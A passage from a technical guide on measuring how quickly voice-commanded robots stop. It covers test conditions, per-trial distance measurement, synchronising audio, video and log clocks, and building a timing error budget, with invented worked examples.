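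| Wording | The permitted commands and what people actually said | Extra words delay the end of the utterance |
| The robot's own noise | Level at the microphone at each test speed | Motors and fans can mask the word |
| Network | Type of connection and its delay during each session | A slow or broken link holds up the command |
| Model version | Name, version, date and settings, including the silence limit | An update can change both speed and accuracy |
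| Task in progress | The movement, any speech by the robot and the length of the conversation | The robot may finish a batch of movements or ignore speech while talking |

Some of these conditions change during the trial. Suppose a robot with an onboard microphone is driving away from a person at 1.0 m/s. The person says "stop" from 1 m behind it, the robot misses the command, and the person repeats it 3 s later, when the robot is 4 m away. In open space, a voice loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so the second command is about 12 decibels quieter at the microphone unless the person shouts. The chance of a successful stop falls as the robot gets farther away, which a test with a stationary speaker and robot could not show.

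The robot's noise depends on its speed. If the motors are louder at 2.0 m/s than at 0.25 m/s, the recogniser is more likely to miss a command at the higher speed, when each second of delay carries the robot farthest. Testing recognition with the robot parked, and braking with nobody speaking, would give two good results but miss this combined effect. Quiet speech caused most of the failures on the automated forklift described earlier, so missed commands are a practical concern for large machines.

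The provider of a cloud-based speech service or language model can replace the version in use between two test sessions without any visible change to the robot's hardware. Authors should therefore record the date of each session and repeat a few stops under the original conditions after any known update.

Testing every combination is impractical, because three levels of each of the eight conditions would make 6,561 combinations, before any variation in speed, load or extension. Starting with one ordinary setting and changing one condition at a time takes only 17 settings. The plan should also include at least one difficult combination, such as a fast robot, a loud room and a distant speaker, because conditions that are harmless separately may cause failures together. Researchers can run a few trials in each setting to find which conditions matter, then run more trials on the worst of them.

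### Measuring the distance in every trial

Measuring only the delay and calculating the distance from the robot's average speed gives the wrong result if the delay is longer at higher speeds, for instance because motor noise slows the recogniser. In the following invented test, half the trials are slow and half are fast, and the base again brakes at 2 m/s².

| Trials | Speed (m/s) | Delay before braking (s) | Distance (m) |
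|---|---|---|---|
| Slow half | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Fast half | 1.5 | 1.80 | 3.26 |
| True average | 1.0 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| Calculated from average speed and delay | 1.0 | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The calculated distance is 31 cm too short. Most of the error, 25 cm, arises because the long delays occur at high speed, so multiplying the average delay by the average speed gives less than the average of their products. The other 6 cm comes from braking, because the average of the squared speeds is larger than the square of the average speed. A bigger problem is that the calculated 1.55 m describes neither group, and in the fast trials the robot travels more than twice that distance before it stops.

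Calculating each trial from its own speed and delay would remove this error, but it would still assume that the robot keeps a steady speed and then brakes evenly. ABB's figures show how far a real machine can depart from that assumption. If axis 1 of the 200 kg variant slowed evenly from 110° per second to rest in 0.74 s, it would turn 40.7°. ABB gives 47.8°, which is 40 cm more at full reach. For the other variant, the same calculation gives 38.5°, but ABB gives 32.6°, which is 36 cm less at full reach. A delay before the brakes act could explain the first difference, and an axis that had not reached its top speed could explain the second.

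A mobile robot may also depart from the formula by turning a corner during the delay, speeding up after leaving a narrow passage, or slowing down because its laser scanner has detected the person who is speaking. In the last case, the distance is short partly because of the scanner. The author should either switch off automatic slowing in a safely fenced test area or mark the trials in which it occurred.

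For each trial, authors should also report the robot's speed at the start event alongside the measured distance. A reader whose robot will move more slowly can then look at the comparable trials and see whether the longest distances came from high speed, a long delay or weak braking. If the robot never stopped, they should record how far it had travelled when the trial ended and mark that distance as a minimum.

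## Recording speech and motion on one clock

A sound recording captures the word "stop", while a video or the robot's log shows the halt. If two devices made these records, their clocks may differ by milliseconds or seconds, and the full difference becomes an error in the measured stopping time. Records on the same clock can also disagree, because software often timestamps data when it arrives, not when the event happened. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls arrival times "at best, indirect clues". One data set can contain several kinds of timestamp. In *EduGage* (2026), which combined laptops, phones and wearable sensors, some timestamps were recorded when a device delivered its data, some when the data reached a receiver, and some were taken from inside the data packets.

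### One camera with its own microphone

The simplest independent instrument is a camera that films the robot and records the speaker. Frames are 33 ms apart at 30 frames a second and 4 ms apart at 240. Taking the midpoint between the last frame before an event and the first frame after it limits the error to half the gap between frames, about 17 ms or 2 ms.

A high frame rate does not help if the picture is too coarse to show the end of the movement. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² takes √(2 × 0.001 / 2) s, or 32 ms, to cover its last millimetre. If the camera cannot resolve movements smaller than a millimetre, the robot may appear to stop up to 32 ms early, which is about eight times the gap between frames at 240 frames a second.

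Sound takes about 9 ms to travel 3 m, so a camera 3 m from the speaker records the end of the word about 9 ms late, and the measured stopping time is too short by the same amount. A microphone on the speaker's collar avoids this error. The robot's own microphone is a poor substitute because it leaves out the time the sound takes to reach the robot, which is part of the delay the person experiences.

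A camera's sound and picture can be offset by an amount that depends on the recording mode. In *Kinematic Interface for the Wild*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) aligned separate cameras using the sounds they all recorded, then checked the alignment by filming the same on-screen clock with every camera. Two cameras of the same model agreed with the clock to within 1.9 ms. For different models, the team had to correct for each mode's offset, which left errors of 2.5 and 4.7 ms.

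An experimenter can measure the delay between picture and sound in a recording by clapping where the speaker will stand. The gap between the hands meeting on video and the sound of the clap includes both the camera's internal delay and the sound's travel time, so one correction covers both.

In *Spatio-Temporal Calibration of a Vehicle-Mounted Microphone Array for Autonomous Driving*, Seegert, Taupitz and colleagues (2026) used balloons to align the microphones and cameras on a van. They timed each burst by its sound and by the balloon's disappearance from the picture. The cameras took 20 frames a second, so a burst could fall anywhere in the 50 ms gap between frames. Errors spread evenly across a gap have a standard deviation equal to the gap divided by √12, here 14.4 ms. Averaging the 51 bursts would have fixed the offset between the audio and camera clocks to within about 4 ms. The team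 reached 1 ms by ruling out offsets that would have placed some bursts outside their gaps. They found that the audio clock lagged the camera by 4.2 ms. The 1 ms precision applies only to this constant offset, and the time of any single burst was still uncertain by up to half a frame.

### Joining several instruments

A shared trigger is the most direct way to synchronize several instruments. In *RoboCap* (2026), a device for recording robot training data, one electrical signal triggers six cameras, with no measurable offset between them. For a spoken stop, an experimenter can connect a small light to the stop signal and place it in the camera's view. The experimenter can also reduce the signal to a safe voltage and record it on the second channel of a sound recorder. This puts the word and the stop signal on one clock, with samples 0.02 ms apart at 48,000 samples a second.

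Where a wire is impractical, the camera can film a time code, a display of another device's clock. *FoMo* (2026), a data set for robot navigation, compared the times in filmed barcodes with the timestamps from the camera's software. It also estimated delays of 56 and 60 ms for two motion sensors. Setting every clock to the same time would not remove such delays.

Two computers can compare clocks over a network. *TeleMultiStream* (2026), a system for steering robots remotely, uses this estimate:

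offset = robot's time − (time request sent + time reply received) / 2

Suppose a laptop sends a request at 10.000 s and receives a reply at 10.020 s, and the reply contains the robot's time, 10.260 s. The robot's clock is then about 0.250 s ahead. This estimate assumes that the robot read its clock halfway through the exchange. If nearly all the delay was in one direction, the estimate could be wrong by almost 10 ms, half the round trip. Repeating the exchange and using the one with the shortest round trip reduces this error. To measure durations on a single device, *TeleMultiStream* uses a monotonic clock, which never jumps when the computer corrects its time of day.

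Clocks also run at slightly different speeds. *RoboCap* allows for an error of 1.81 parts per million, or 6.5 ms an hour. A cheaper clock with an error of 20 parts per million would drift by 12 ms in ten minutes, but by only 0.06 ms in a three-second trial. Clapping before every trial is therefore more reliable than clapping once at the start of the session.

Motion capture, which tracks chosen points on the robot in three dimensions, suits arms whose elbow and gripper stop at different times. Its clock also needs aligning. *exUMI* (2025) recorded one repeated movement with a motion-capture system and an ordinary camera, then found the time shift that made the two paths match. The error was less than 5 ms.

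Joint encoders, which measure each joint's angle, can detect movements too small for most cameras, but their readings take time to reach the log.

### Four delays in a robot arm

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, measured such delays on a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They made the joints swing gently in a smooth, regular cycle. A camera filmed both a printed marker on the end of the arm and a screen showing the computer's time. The computer recorded the commands, the joint readings, the camera's timestamps and the arrival time of each image.

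| Delay | Records compared | Result (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking an image to the camera's timestamp | Filmed time code and timestamp | 17.7 ± 1.8 |
| Camera's timestamp to arrival at the computer | Timestamp and arrival time | 32.8 ± 3.3 |
| Command to motion | Commanded cycle and filmed marker | 15.3 ± 5.4 |
| Motion to joint reading at the computer | Filmed marker and joint readings | 26.4 ± 6.2 |

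The camera took 30 frames a second, so the 15.3 ms delay is less than half the gap between frames. The team could still measure it because the motion repeated. A delay shifts the whole cycle, by 2.8° if the cycle lasts 2 s, and many frames together show that shift more precisely than any one frame. A stop happens once, so there are no repeated cycles to compare, but an author can measure the delays in advance and subtract them from the log.

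Suppose this arm stopped moving at exactly 2.000 s. The joint readings would show it stopping at about 2.026 s, and video frames timestamped on arrival would show it stopping at about 2.051 s. The two times would differ by 24 ms even though one computer had recorded both on one clock.

The screen may introduce error. In an earlier calibration of this kind, Yang, Hu and colleagues (*Realtime-VLA V2*, 2026) corrected for the screen's display delay by comparing the screen with a strip of lights driven directly by the computer's clock. Wu and colleagues do not mention this correction. If their screen was 10 ms late and they did not allow for it, the true command-to-motion delay would be about 25 ms and the true feedback delay about 16 ms. The sum of the two would stay the same, because the computer itself recorded both the command and the reading.

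Other robots can have very different delays. The arm in *Realtime-VLA V2* followed its commands 150 ms late, about ten times the delay that Wu and colleagues measured. Neither figure is a stopping time. Yang, Hu and colleagues found that the lag is roughly constant during steady motion, but that after a command to stop, the remaining movement dies away exponentially:

speed = initial speed × e^(−t/τ)

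Here t is the time since the command, and τ is about equal to the steady lag if the lag comes entirely from the controller. The speed falls to a hundredth of its initial value after 4.6 × τ, which is 0.69 s for a lag of 150 ms and 0.07 s for a lag of 15.3 ms. Reporting the 150 ms lag as the time to halt would leave out more than half a second of movement.

### Timing the loss of power

A voltage probe can time the electrical side of a stop, but its reading is hard to interpret when the power goes off. This problem arose in tests of the *Athena* rescue robot's radio emergency stop. A voltage divider, a pair of resistors that lowers the voltage to a measurable level, connected the robot's motor-power output back to the handheld sender. The sender both issued the command and detected the change in power, so there was no second clock to align. The table gives the results for 1,000 switches in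 each setting.

| Setting | Mean (ms) | Longest (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view, 12 m | 8 ± 3 | 29 |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 ± 5 | 113 |
| Through a building wall, 12 m | 33 ± 29 | 128 |
| Through a glass door, 12 m | 8 ± 4 | 62 |
| Clear view, 12 m, slow long-range radio only | 249 ± 4 | 268 |

The developers measured these times until the power came back on because the voltage falls slowly after a cut. For instance, a 100-microfarad capacitor discharging only through 10,000 ohms would take 2.3 s to fall to a tenth of its voltage. They also did so because the robot cuts the power by itself after 300 ms without a message, and in a test of power removal this automatic cut could look like the effect of a stop command. The automatic cut can't turn the power on, so it can't distort a test of power return.

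The substitution is reasonable for the radio link, because a "stop" message should take as long to arrive as a "go" message. It leaves out the robot's movement, any difference between how fast the switches turn off and on, and how long stored charge can keep the motors working. It also leaves out the case in which the radio link breaks just before someone presses the button. The robot might then keep its power until the 300 ms had passed, which is longer than any time in the table.

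An experimenter can time torque removal by measuring the current in the motor's supply wires. A motor needs current to produce torque, so leftover voltage elsewhere in the circuit matters less. A current probe connected to the sound recorder's second channel would record torque removal on the same clock as the spoken word.

### An error budget for one trial

Suppose a camera films the invented mobile base at 240 frames a second from 3 m away. In the recording, the base appears to stop 1.760 s after the word ends. In an earlier test, the sound of a clap from the speaker's position reached the soundtrack 24 ms after the hands met in the picture, and 9 ms of that delay was travel time.

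| Source of error | Correction (ms) | Remaining error (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the end of the word | 0 | ±50 |
| Delay between picture and sound | +24 | ±5 |
| Gap between frames | 0 | ±2 |
| Last millimetre of movement | +16 | ±16 |
| Total | +40 | ±73 |

The corrected time is 1.800 s. The ±50 ms for marking the word reflects how far trained annotators can differ, and the ±5 ms is slightly more than the largest error that Yang, Wang and colleagues found. The apparent halt may be anywhere from 0 to 32 ms early, so the correction is 16 ms, half of that range.

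The total of ±73 ms assumes that every error takes its largest value in the same direction. *SyncHeC* (2026), which calibrates cameras on robot arms, adds errors in the same cautious way and gets 1.50 ms for its own timing reference. If the errors are independent, they rarely all reach their largest values together, so the square root of the sum of their squares, √(50² + 5² + 2² + 16²) or 53 ms, is more realistic.

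Nearly all of that error comes from marking the word. Filming at 30 frames a second would raise the frame error to ±17 ms but the combined error only to 55 ms. A second person to mark the recordings would therefore help more than a faster camera. If timing starts at a light connected to the stop signal, there is no word to mark, so the frame rate matters much more.

Timing errors affect the measured distance differently. The base is moving at 1.0 m/s when the word ends, so a 50 ms error in the word's end time shifts the measured distance by 5 cm. The same error in the time the motion ends barely changes the distance, because the base has almost stopped.

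Neither Ding and colleagues nor Xiao and Cossovich name the instrument they used to time spoken stops, so readers cannot draw up a similar budget for either result. Random errors in marking the words would partly cancel over many trials, but a constant delay in a camera or log would remain in the median. Ding and colleagues recommend synchronised records of the sensors, events and robot for future work.

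### When the video should overrule the log

An author should correct both records for their known delays, then compare the remaining difference with the combined error. If the difference is larger, the author should normally use the video to determine when the robot stopped and how far it moved, provided that the clocks have passed a check and every moving part is in view.

The video is most clearly needed when the log contains only commands, because a robot can keep moving for more than a second after a command for zero speed, as it did in the simulations by Li and colleagues. Sensor readings can mislead too. If the invented base locked its wheels on the slippery floor from the previous section, it would slide for about 0.68 s while its wheel encoders read zero. A motor encoder can also miss the swaying of a flexible arm. If a category 0 stop cuts power to the computer as well as the motors,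 the log may end before the robot stops moving.

The log is better than the video for recording events that cannot be seen, such as the endpoint decision and the stop signal. It may also show joint movements too small for the camera to resolve. Authors should publish both the log time and the video time, even when they rely on the video. A constant difference between the two across all trials suggests an uncorrected delay, while a difference in only a few trials is more likely to come from a sliding wheel or a gap in the log.
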